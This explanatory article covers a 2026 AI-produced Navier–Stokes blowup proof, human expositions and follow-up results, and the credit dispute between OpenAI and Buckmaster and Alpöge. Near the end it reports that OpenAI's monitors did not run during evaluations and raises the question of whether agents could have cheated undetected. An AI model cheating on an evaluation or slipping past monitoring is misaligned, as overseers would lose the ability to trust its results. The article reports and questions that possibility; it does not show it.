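The Lean proof's other departure from the written proof is in the uniqueness lemma. To show that two solutions agree, OpenAI has to bound the energy that pressure carries out through a large sphere and show that it becomes negligible as the sphere grows. The Lean proof divides the integral differently, uses other inequalities and reaches a different bound, so it provides no evidence that the written argument for this lemma is correct.

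Bastounis and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming the written proof is wrong. They expect more mismatches and think substantial ones are very likely in the Euler files. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. But that theorem is about a method that would work on every possible text, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular paper.

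This fits OpenAI's own description of the files, which mentions formalizations of "the results" in the two papers but not their arguments. The Lean check establishes that statements C and D are true. Readers have to judge whether the 166 pages explain why, and in September Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly said they had read them in full. Constantin and colleagues built a theorem on precise properties of the flow that they extracted from the manuscript, but they stated that they did not claim to have verified the construction.

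### Lei and Ren's versions

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai worked through the whole argument and wrote a two-part exposition of it. In the first part, which dates from September, the month of the announcement, they construct the background flow and call OpenAI's work "a major advance". In the second part they add the waves and the corrections. The exposition runs to more than 280 pages, much longer than the original, because Lei and Ren write out calculations that OpenAI compressed and explain how the pieces determine one another.

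Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution in either part, which is a little modest. In the first, they introduce a simpler linear model of the core that makes OpenAI's choices there easier to understand. In the second, they match the waves to the complete stress of the background from the start, whereas OpenAI matches only its leading part. They also recompute the pressure once per cycle instead of after every operation. These changes are good evidence that they understood the argument, because safely rearranging a proof of this kind takes more than paraphrasing it.

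On November 27, eighty days after the announcement, Lei and Ren finished a simplified proof that does not depend on the earlier papers. It keeps the spinning core, the annulus and the two families of waves, and changes three parts of the construction.

In OpenAI's version, the background flow satisfies its equation only up to an error that vanishes faster than any power of q, even after an infinite series of corrections. Lei and Ren replace the series with a finite assembly, and their background flow satisfies the equation exactly.

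They also let the exterior fluid move along the axis as well as around it. When the speed along the axis is 1/√2 (about 71%) of the speed around it, two contributions to one of the five integrals cancel, and a small adjustable excess sets that integral to whatever value the core requires. The earlier background used three intermediate stretches to give the integrals their required values, and these are no longer necessary.

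The largest change is to the correction cycles. OpenAI makes a correction, computes the new errors, corrects those, and continues without end. After an initial round, Lei and Ren instead look for a correction that accounts for the errors it will cause. This is a fixed-point problem, which means finding an input that a given map returns unchanged. Exactly one such input exists if the map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. For instance, repeatedly applying the map x → x/2 + 1 leads to 2 from any starting number.

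The map for the fluid is not a contraction at first, because each application produces a function with fewer derivatives than the one it started from. Lei and Ren get around this by discarding all frequencies above a cutoff, which limits how much taking a derivative can enlarge a function, and working on small groups of neighbouring length scales. The map then becomes a contraction on sufficiently small scales. They take the correction for each scale from the group centred on it and show that the corrections from neighbouring groups agree closely enough for the force to remain smooth.

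The simplified paper also shows how little outside force the blowup needs if the fluid may start in motion. One can take the flow from a millionth of a time unit before the blowup and rescale it so that the remaining time becomes one unit. By the rescaling rule, lengths then grow by a factor of 1,000, speeds fall by the same factor, and the force falls by a factor of a billion. Starting later makes the force even smaller. For any positive bound, Lei and Ren obtain a flow with a smooth, nonzero initial velocity that blows up under a smooth force below that bound.

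## The research the proof drew on and the problem it left open

Lei and Ren could make the force as small as they liked, but they still needed one. Most specialists had been trying to produce a blowup with no force. The main exceptions were two mathematicians in Spain, Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University and Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, who had spent several years learning what a force makes possible.

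### Two ways to look for a blowup

The usual approach relied on computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou of Caltech and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and a singularity appeared to form at the wall. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that one does form by computing an approximate solution, bounding every error in the computation, and showing that a true solution lies close by. (Quanta Magazine credited both the simulation and the proof to Hou and Luo.) Solutions of this type are self-similar, or nearly so. A single profile keeps its shape as it shrinks toward a point, so the mathematician has to find one fixed shape instead of following a changing flow.

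But the prize problem has no walls. Specialists expected any self-similar blowup without a wall to be unstable, meaning that the slightest error in the starting flow would carry the fluid away from the singularity. Ordinary simulations tend to miss unstable blowups.

Martínez-Zoroa took another route, without computers, in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Laín-Sanclemente, who had worked on the method with both of them, explained it step by step in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026). The method builds the flow from infinitely many waves, or layers. Each layer occupies a smaller region around the future singular point than the one before and oscillates much faster. Martínez-Zoroa calls the full set of layers an "infinite cascade".

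### How the cascade works

As an invented example, suppose that the first three layers have top speeds of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 and frequencies of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. A layer's steepness, or how quickly its velocity changes from point to point, is roughly its speed times its frequency, which gives 10, 100 and 1,000. If the pattern continues, the speeds of all the layers add up to only 1/9, but the steepness grows without limit. This already counts as a blowup for the Euler equations, because a smooth Euler flow breaks down when its vorticity, the local rate of rotation, becomes infinite, even if its speed stays bounded.

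The force introduces each layer at a tiny size. The velocity gradient of the earlier layers then amplifies it exponentially, until it becomes the steepest part of the flow and can amplify the next one. Each stage takes less time than the one before, and if the stages shorten fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Slow layers affect fast ones, but Tao (2026) noted on Mastodon on September 8 that there is "barely any feedback" from the fast waves to the slow flow. This simplifies the analysis, because the equation for each layer involves only that layer and the earlier ones. The earlier flow is almost linear across such a small region and almost constant during such a short time. A layer could still disturb itself through the term (u · ∇)u, but this effect vanishes for a plane wave whose velocity runs parallel to its crests, because the wave then carries no fluid from crest to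 trough. This leaves a few ordinary differential equations for each layer's position, shape and strength.

### Why the force came out rough

Every "almost" in that argument leaves an error, and the force has to make up for it. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, wrote the scheme for a general equation N(u) = f. Starting from a slow flow with N(u_lo) = f_lo, one adds a fast correction u_hi and obtains

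N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi.

The aim is to make u_hi relatively large while keeping f_hi very small.

Each f_hi is smooth, but their sum may not be, because each derivative multiplies a wave's size by its frequency. In the invented example, suppose a layer of frequency q leaves an error of size q^(−3/2). The three errors are 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.000000001. Their first derivatives are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which also have a finite sum if the pattern continues. But the second derivatives grow from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so the total force has a first derivative but no second derivative.

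Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2023), in *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations*, were in a similar position. Their force had a first derivative in space that changed by at most a constant times d^α over a distance d, for any α below 1/2. Roughly, it had just under one and a half derivatives, whereas statement C requires infinitely many.

With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a fluid with friction in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024). "Hypodissipative" means the friction is weaker than in the true equations, especially at small scales. The force in this paper was also rough.

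### What Alpöge and Buckmaster released on September 7

Late on September 7, Alpöge and Buckmaster released blowup results with smooth forces for three equations. They worked with Matei Coiculescu on the porous media equation, which describes a fluid of varying density seeping through a material such as sand. The second result was for the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid that rises or sinks because of temperature differences. The third was for the three-dimensional Euler equations. The table compares the forces in these results with those in the earlier papers by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their co-authors.

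| Equation | Earlier force | Force on September 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Porous media | All derivatives in space, smoothness in time not proved | Smooth |
| Boussinesq | One derivative in space, α below about 0.155 | Smooth |
| Euler | One derivative in space, α below 0.5 | Smooth |
| Hypodissipative Navier–Stokes | One derivative in space, some small α | No paper released |

They believed that they also had a proof for the hypodissipative equations, but they had not finished checking it.

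The work relied heavily on AI. Alpöge and Buckmaster write in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* that they gave Anthropic's Claude ideas from their porous media work and other papers and tried various forms of solution with it. They had a first blowup solution on August 15 and a Lean check of it on August 22. They call Claude's first write-up "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Over the following weeks they rewrote and simplified the argument with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu write in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* that, for the porous media equation, Claude first reproduced the older proof and then generated an overcomplicated extension, which the three simplified using their own ideas.

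To make the force smooth, they corrected each layer many times and increased the number of corrections from layer to layer. In the porous media paper, a layer with parameter β receives about 1/β² corrections, after which roughly the first 1/(4β) − 10 derivatives of its contribution to the force are tiny. With β = 1/80 that means 6,400 corrections and 10 derivatives, and with β = 1/160 it means 25,600 and 30. Since β tends to zero along the cascade, the layers' contributions to any given derivative of the force, such as the twentieth, are tiny from some layer onward, and they add up to a finite total.

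As Alpöge and Buckmaster acknowledge, the principle of correcting smaller layers more thoroughly came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who used it in 2024 to make their porous media force smooth in space. They also remarked that smoothness in time should follow with further analysis, so the September step was fairly small for porous media. It was larger for Boussinesq and Euler, where Alpöge and Buckmaster also needed a different way for one layer to prepare the next.

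Their Boussinesq flow begins with cold fluid above warm. Fluid that drifts upward is then warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising, so a small temperature wave grows at a rate of up to √A, where A is the existing temperature gradient. A gradient 100 times steeper makes the next wave grow ten times as fast. But each wave also creates a shear that would disrupt the next one. The force therefore turns the wave and the temperature gradient together until buoyancy cancels the shear, then holds them in place while the next wave grows. Each wave is exactly linear near its centre, and all later layers fit inside that region, so Alpöge and Buckmaster can add any number of corrections outside it without disturbing the growth. For the Euler equations, they adapted the mechanism to a rotating fluid, with circulation in place of temperature.

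On September 7, Tao judged that the method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents had produced their proof two days earlier.

### What OpenAI's proof owes to the programme

OpenAI's agents could look up the older papers in their stored copy of the internet, but they could not have used those of September 7. Whether they benefited from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished drafts is part of the dispute over credit. The influence of the older papers is clearest in the Euler result that OpenAI later added to the Navier–Stokes prompts. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* constructs a cascade. A smooth flow amplifies a small localized oscillation, which then takes up the right position to amplify the next, and so on. The cascade works without a force, which none of the programme's results for smooth data had done.

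The Navier–Stokes proof resembles the cascade less closely, and looks like a hybrid of the cascade and self-similar approaches. Like the cascade, it uses the force to absorb what is left over, relies on tiny waves that grow by drawing energy from a larger flow, and adds more and more corrections near the singular point. But in a cascade the waves become the singularity, since each one takes over as the background for the next. In OpenAI's flow the spinning core becomes singular, much as in the self-similar approach, and no wave replaces it. The proof also depends on feedback from the fast waves to the slow flow, which the cascade barely uses. It needs this feedback because the waves' average momentum flux has to cancel the stress in the annulus.

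Mathematicians have nonetheless tended to see the proof as part of the programme. Laín-Sanclemente lists both of OpenAI's manuscripts among the works on layer cascades. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Scientific American reported that the AI had used the approach Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

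Fefferman and Buckmaster spoke before anyone could have worked through the 166-page proof, so they were judging its general strategy more than its details. Their judgement of the strategy seems fair. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a force could turn an intractable problem into a series of manageable ones, at a time when hardly anyone else was trying. OpenAI's agents did not need that work to learn that a force was allowed, though, because statements C and D include one.

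### The objection to the force

Because the proof relied so heavily on a force, some mathematicians doubted that OpenAI had solved the problem they cared about. Howlett reported on September 21, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that many experts found the approach unnatural. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the Clay problem was settled but told Howlett, "The most important problem is unsolved." He meant the problem of whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Martínez-Zoroa acknowledged that most other groups had been working on that problem.

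Córdoba defended the force. "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force," he said, so including one "makes complete sense".

Not every force changes how a fluid flows. In a fluid of constant density, for instance, the pressure balances uniform gravity exactly, so the flow is the same as it would be without gravity. To affect the flow, a force has to vary from place to place in a way that pressure cannot balance, as the push of a propeller does. OpenAI's force is much more special than a propeller's, because OpenAI chose the flow first and calculated the force from it.

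Howlett called statement C a "loophole". That is a little harsh, since Fefferman spelled out this alternative in the official description, and nobody Howlett quoted denied that the proof met statement C's terms. Silvestre's objection is about the theorem's value and would apply equally without the prize. If all unforced fluids stayed smooth, OpenAI's theorem would still be true, but it would mainly describe what a carefully designed force can do.

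### What Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved

Howlett's article also relied on a theorem that Constantin and colleagues had posted on September 17. It concerns a possible singularity at the origin at time 0, in a fluid with viscosity 1, and looks only at the ball of radius 1 around the origin from time −1 onward. The flow u must be a suitable weak solution, as in the 1982 theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg, and smooth before time 0. Write v for the average of u over all rotations about the vertical axis, and v_r, v_θ and v_z for its components away from, around and along that axis. Fix a number h between 0 and 1/2. The theorem has four further conditions:

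- **Bounded force:** the force and its first and second derivatives in space stay below a fixed bound up to time 0.
- **Analytic force:** at each time before 0 the force is real analytic in space, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Away from the edge of the ball, the estimates behind this must hold uniformly over any closed stretch of time that ends before 0.
- **Anisotropic growth:** for some constant C and all whole numbers a, b ≥ 0 with a + b ≤ 2,

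  |∂_r^a ∂_z^b v_r| ≤ C(−t)^(−1/2 − a/2 − (1/2−h)b)

  and |∂_r^a ∂_z^b v_θ| and |∂_r^a ∂_z^b v_z| are at most C(−t)^(−1/2 − h − a/2 − (1/2−h)b).
- **Axisymmetric core:** at each time before 0 the whole flow u is exactly symmetric about the axis in some ball around the origin. The ball may shrink at any rate.

Constantin and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, u is axisymmetric in the entire ball of radius 1 and its speed stays bounded near the origin as t approaches 0, so there is no singularity.

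OpenAI's flow meets the conditions on growth and on the core, and its force is bounded as required. Since the flow blows up, the theorem implies that its force cannot be analytic. The force also cannot be zero near the singular point, because it would then be analytic there. The same holds for any other construction whose flow meets both conditions and whose force is bounded in the same sense.

The proof has two stages. The first shows that the flow must be axisymmetric if the force is analytic. An analytic force makes the flow analytic in space at each time before 0, and the values of an analytic function in a small ball determine it everywhere in a connected region. (The function that equals e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and zero for x ≤ 0 is smooth but does not have this property.) The difference between the flow and a rotated copy of itself vanishes in the core, so it vanishes in the whole ball.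 This rules out OpenAI's waves in the annulus, because they vary around the axis. The second stage, which is harder and takes up most of the paper, shows that an axisymmetric flow with these growth rates cannot become singular.

Howlett took the theorem to show that OpenAI's method "can never be extended to solve the full problem". This is right if the method must have an exactly axisymmetric core and the stated growth rates. But the theorem doesn't cover a modified construction in which the waves extend weakly into the core, or one whose core shrinks in different proportions. Silvestre also claimed more than the theorem shows when he said it essentially proved that the forced formulation differs from the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. The theorem concerns one family of flows and leaves open whether others blow up without a force.

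### Blowup without a force

Mathematicians soon began removing the force from the cascades. In October, Zheng (2026) did this for porous media in *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing*, and Mimi Dai posted a result on the same equation that month. In November, in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) constructed a smooth flow in periodic space that blows up with no force. The flow's speed stays bounded while its vorticity at the origin tends to infinity, and it remains smooth everywhere else up to the moment of blowup.

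Without a force, the flow itself has to turn each wave into position. Alpöge and colleagues used waves that Alex Craik and William Criminale had studied, which are exact solutions on top of a linear background flow. One component of the background's gradient, ν, helps a new wave grow, and another, η, turns it and eventually ends the growth. If ε = η/ν is small, the wave grows by a factor of at least a constant times e^(1/√ε). The exponential is about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and about 5 × 10²¹ for ε = 0.0004. The turning also orients the wave so that its shear can amplify the next one.

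The other difficulty was that there was no longer a force to absorb the errors. Only the initial velocity could still be chosen, and in a flow that amplifies disturbances, a small change at the start can become enormous. Alpöge and colleagues therefore required each correction to leave the final position of every fluid particle unchanged, at least to first order, and worked out the initial velocity that achieves this. It is like working out how to throw a ball so that it lands on a chosen spot. They gave the waves a profile that limits the curvature of the pressure, which ensures that the problem has exactly one solution.

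OpenAI had already proved unforced Euler blowup in open space in September. The November paper added a flow in periodic space, a separate Lean check and a human-readable proof of about 50 pages. Anthropic models wrote the first version from the authors' drafts, and the authors then rewrote it with Claude and Codex, replacing parts of the argument with their own ideas. The authors also say that Alpöge and Buckmaster had an unpublished proof for forced Euler before OpenAI released its Euler paper, and that this proof used the same mechanism as OpenAI's, including the same reduced equations.

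On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released the unforced Navier–Stokes result, which answers Silvestre's question. The fluid has ordinary friction and no outside force, and it blows up in finite time. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. A discretely self-similar flow turns into a smaller, faster copy of itself at regular stages, but it doesn't have to keep the same shape in between. This is the scenario that conservation of energy could not rule out. Tao described Alpöge and Buckmaster's strategy as one of the expected paths.

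The result therefore draws more on the computer-assisted approach of Hou and others than on the cascade. Buckmaster had also worked on this approach, and in 2023 he and three colleagues published an approximate self-similar profile for the Euler equations, found with neural networks.

Alpöge and Buckmaster released a Lean formalization along with the paper. Tao found the overall strategy clear but said the write-up needed more work before it would be a proper, professionally written proof. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the 79-page paper depended on a numerical calculation its authors had not yet released. Readers can follow the reasoning but cannot repeat the calculation until it is released.

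The result does not contradict Constantin and colleagues' theorem. A force of zero is analytic, so the theorem covers every unforced flow that meets its conditions on growth and on the core. Alpöge and Buckmaster's flow must therefore break at least one of those conditions. A discretely self-similar flow shrinks by the same factor in every direction from one copy to the next, whereas the growth condition requires the flow to vary more slowly along the axis than across it.

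Silvestre was right in September that the unforced problem remained open, and OpenAI's proof doesn't settle it. A result in November showed that Navier–Stokes fluids can also blow up without a force. That makes the use of a force in OpenAI's proof look less like a trick, because blowup doesn't depend on a force designed to cause it.

### The prize

The objection hardly affects the prize, because Fefferman's description gives the four statements equal standing. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded the prize, and the November result may be a second solution for it to consider. If Alpöge and Buckmaster's starting flow meets Fefferman's conditions, their theorem disproves the corresponding smoothness statement, A or B, and also proves C or D, because a force of zero is smooth.

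After the two-year wait, the institute will have to decide whose work the solution depended on. Under its rules, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive a share of the prize for ideas they published before any AI system worked on the problem.

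## The dispute over credit between OpenAI and Buckmaster and Alpöge

OpenAI and the two mathematicians agree on most of the dates between September 1 and September 8, 2026, but disagree about what Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said to Buckmaster on two calls on Sunday, September 6. They have also not settled whether OpenAI's model benefited from work the pair had done with OpenAI's products. Buckmaster gave his version in a four-page statement he released with the papers of September 7. OpenAI answered in its announcement the next day, and Bubeck answered on X.

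### The rumour

OpenAI says it heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and later realized the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that there had been "rumors on the internet last week" about Anthropic's models and that OpenAI was curious whether its own models could do it too.

Peter Woit of Columbia University could find no such rumour on the internet from September 1. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), a blog post of September 9, he dated the public version to September 4. He probably meant a post by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI and predicted that Anthropic would announce a solution of Navier–Stokes by Claude. According to *The Navier-Stokes Week* (eChai Ventures, 2026), a collection of posts from those days, Curran's prediction drew 3.4 million views and he later said that he had no independent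 information. The collection also dates the prediction to two days before Buckmaster's first email to OpenAI. That conflicts with Woit's date, because Buckmaster wrote on September 3.

Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour. He had heard third-hand from an OpenAI employee that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, and on Wednesday, September 2, a different friend at OpenAI told him it had solved two. None of the OpenAI people spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI therefore probably acted on private talk among its own staff, regardless of what Altman later saw on the internet.

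Nobody has established how news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to the company. Woit repeated a rumour that Alpöge had told colleagues at Anthropic he was close to a solution, and that this reached OpenAI, possibly with some of the method. Bubeck says Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted on the Wednesday. OpenAI says its agents were already running by then.

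### Buckmaster's email of September 3

On Thursday, September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a prominent mathematician at OpenAI, whom he does not name. He said that the rumour was probably about him, that his work with Alpöge was a personal collaboration and not an Anthropic project, and that they would soon post a paper and its formalization together. He added that he paid for his group's AI tools out of his research funds, including a large bill to OpenAI. He warned of confusion over which problem they had solved, but did not name the problem or the method.

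The mathematician replied the same day that details would help "to avoid competing here", and offered computing resources. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents had been working on the Millennium problems for two days by then, but the reply, as quoted by Buckmaster, does not mention the agents.

Buckmaster suggested a conversation the following week. On Friday OpenAI asked to meet that day, and he again proposed the following week. At 12:45 on Sunday it asked whether he could meet "at any point today". OpenAI says it contacted the pair after its proof had passed the Lean check, to offer a concurrent release. That doesn't explain Friday's request, which came a day before there was a proof. Sunday's request does fit this account. Even if Buckmaster was giving New York time, it was 9:45 in San Francisco, and by OpenAI's figures the check had finished by about 9 a.m.

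### The calls of September 6

Bubeck first sent Alpöge a text message, and has confirmed that a screenshot of it is genuine. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quoted the message, in which Bubeck wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", that all the academic accolades would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that OpenAI would share everything, including the prompts. When Alpöge asked for the precise theorem, the answer was blowup with a smooth force, in both open and periodic space.

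Buckmaster spoke twice that afternoon with Bubeck and the mathematician he had emailed. The word "forced" alarmed him because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen to attack the problem using a smooth force, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. He did not believe that a model given only the problem statement would find that approach in a few days.

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's side showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. Other details came out during the call, as colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over the company's internal chat. A team had worked on the problem, starting with the unforced version. The team had also given the model easier problems, including Euler, and used Codex to write the prompt Buckmaster saw. After some delay, OpenAI's side agreed that they had sent the first prompt within the past few days, after information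 about the pair's work had reached the company.

Buckmaster also asked whether the model had access to, or had been trained on, the Codex sessions in which he and Alpöge kept all their drafts. OpenAI's side told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer.

Buckmaster describes two offers. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and complained that it would all be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic.

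Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. By his account, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" When Buckmaster asked what he meant, Bubeck said that if Buckmaster did not want him to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice." Alpöge later received a text suggesting that he and Bubeck talk alone, since Buckmaster might not be "fully rational right now", but he declined. Bubeck emailed Buckmaster that night asking to talk on Monday, and Buckmaster did not respond.

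### The early release

The pair had wanted to spend weeks turning their machine-generated proofs into readable papers. Instead they worked through Sunday night, they later told Deane Yang, a mathematician in Buckmaster's department. Yang described the meeting in a comment on Woit's post. They released three papers and the statement just before midnight on Monday. Buckmaster apologized for the presentation, called the Euler paper "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure.

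He acknowledged that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and could not tell how the model had found it or whether the model had used the pair's data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote.

### OpenAI's replies

In its announcement about twelve hours later, OpenAI said that it had contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It said it had offered a joint announcement recognizing their priority, and only then learned that their result was for the forced Euler equations. It recognized their priority on that result. It also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was released, and that "no specific user data was accessed". However, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

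Bubeck, who had already called the allegations "false and inflammatory", gave a fuller reply on X that day. He says he was surprised to hear on the call that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes, and that the two sides then brainstormed. One idea was that Buckmaster should be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck says this was when he remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work.

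The two accounts differ less on this point than their tone suggests. Buckmaster reports Bubeck's remarks alongside the offer of a paper on OpenAI's result, and Bubeck places them in the same context. Buckmaster does not clearly accuse Bubeck of trying to take Alpöge's name off the Euler papers. They still disagree about whether Bubeck demanded Alpöge's removal or regretted a complication. Bubeck's reason makes sense for a company protecting an unreleased model, but it does not fit easily with his own text, in which he had promised the accolades to both Buckmaster and Alpöge.

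Alpöge posted a harsher account on X. He was on neither call, but wrote that he heard a loud conversation in the hallway in which "a millennium prize was offered" if his name came off the paper. OpenAI could not award the prize, but Altman says the company offered to suggest that the pair receive it. Alpöge added that he did not care about authorship of that step and would have been glad to collaborate.

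Bubeck also says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He had wanted to offer them OpenAI's internal model so they could close the gap to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to do that with an Anthropic employee involved. Yang, who sympathized with Buckmaster, also wrote that Anthropic had let Alpöge use internal models. The use of these models is compatible with Buckmaster's description of the collaboration as personal, but it means Anthropic's technology played a larger part than that word implies.

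Bubeck admits to a version of the career remark. He says that he had faced "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he asked why anyone would risk their career over them. He apologized for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he retracted them immediately. Altman wrote that everyone at OpenAI had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout", but he was relying on what his team had told him over the weekend.

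The table separates what the two sides accept from what remains open, and lists the private records that could help.

| Subject | Accepted by both sides | Contested or unknown | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | OpenAI began after hearing a rumour about the pair's work | Whether the rumour included their method | OpenAI's internal messages; dated prompts |
| Human input | Staff set easier problems and used Codex in prompting | Whether this was "very little" | The full set of prompts |
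| Authorship | Bubeck raised Alpöge's job at Anthropic as an obstacle | Whether he demanded Alpöge's removal | Notes of the calls; the internal chat |
| Career remark | Bubeck made it in some form | Whether it was a threat, and whether he retracted it at once | Notes of the calls |
| User data | The pair used OpenAI's products | Whether their drafts entered training | Account settings; training data |

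Much of the press did not distinguish between these matters. For instance, Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, put plagiarism and the influence of the Codex work into one headline. But OpenAI could have chosen the problem because of a rumour without training on anyone's drafts, and a model could have trained on the drafts without copying the proof in them.

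### Whether a rumour guided the choice of problem

OpenAI has admitted that a rumour prompted the run. The timelines in The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) show that OpenAI dates the launch two days before Buckmaster's email. If that date is right, his email did not prompt the run, but the date rests on OpenAI's word.

Even a vague rumour of a proof is useful, because it suggests that current AI can solve the problem. Willison compared the case to computer security. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had pointed out that hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough to find it, since anyone can set agents to look for it. Willison wondered whether news of an unpublished proof might likewise lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to prove the result first.

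It is less clear whether the rumour also guided OpenAI's method. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote on X that OpenAI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", but he gave no source in the post. The version of the rumour that Glazer eventually reconstructed suggests otherwise. It was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be *true*. For Navier–Stokes, that would naturally mean smoothness, so anyone who believed the rumour would have put the agents on statements A and B.

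OpenAI's choice of Euler problem is further evidence against a detailed leak. Someone who knew that the pair were working on Euler with a smooth force would probably have started with that version, but OpenAI's agents solved the unforced one. A team that gives its agents all four official statements also doesn't need a tip to try the forced ones.

Buckmaster's suspicion is still reasonable, because OpenAI's side told him that the work had started on the unforced problem, and OpenAI's published account doesn't date the first prompts for C and D. If OpenAI sent those prompts on September 1 with the rest, a leaked method would have added little at the start. If it sent them on Thursday or Friday, what its staff had heard in between would matter a great deal, because hearing the word "forced" could have been enough for them to know where to move thousands of agents.

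Using a rumour to pick a problem is not misconduct by itself, and mathematicians did it before AI. Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalled someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. That researcher posted a similar result not long afterwards, and the first person could do little about it.

### Whether private sessions entered training

Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions could have influenced OpenAI's proof in three ways. OpenAI's staff could have read the sessions, the agents could have looked them up during the run, or the model could have learned from them in training. OpenAI denies the first two but concedes that it can't rule out the third.

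In support of OpenAI's denials, Noam Brown, one of its researchers, wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security clusters without live web access. He also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and The Next Web recalled an earlier incident, involving a hijacked German wiki, that no monitoring system caught. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked in the New York Times, as quoted in The Week's *Proof* (2026), whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell" if its agents had cheated. The reliability of OpenAI's denial depends on its logs, which no outsider has inspected.

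Training is a separate matter, because a model can learn from a text without anyone looking it up later. According to *your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, as every such company does. "De-identified" normally means that a company has removed names and account details, but a draft proof without its author's name still contains the proof.

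OpenAI's usual rules don't settle whether it trained on Buckmaster's and Alpöge's conversations. Axios reported that by default OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type in or get back, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Buckmaster says he paid from research funds, but that doesn't establish the type of account or its settings. Alpöge may have used another account. The two men could clear up which rules applied by publishing their plans and settings. If every account was excluded from training, the suspicion would be much weaker.

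The dates allow for the possibility that OpenAI trained its new model on the pair's sessions. They had their first Euler and Boussinesq blowup on August 15, and training began on August 28. OpenAI did not say how recent the training data was, so Buckmaster went too far when he wrote on Mastodon after the announcement that OpenAI was "openly admitting" to using data from after his discovery. The pair had been working for most of a year, so older sessions could also have gone into earlier models.

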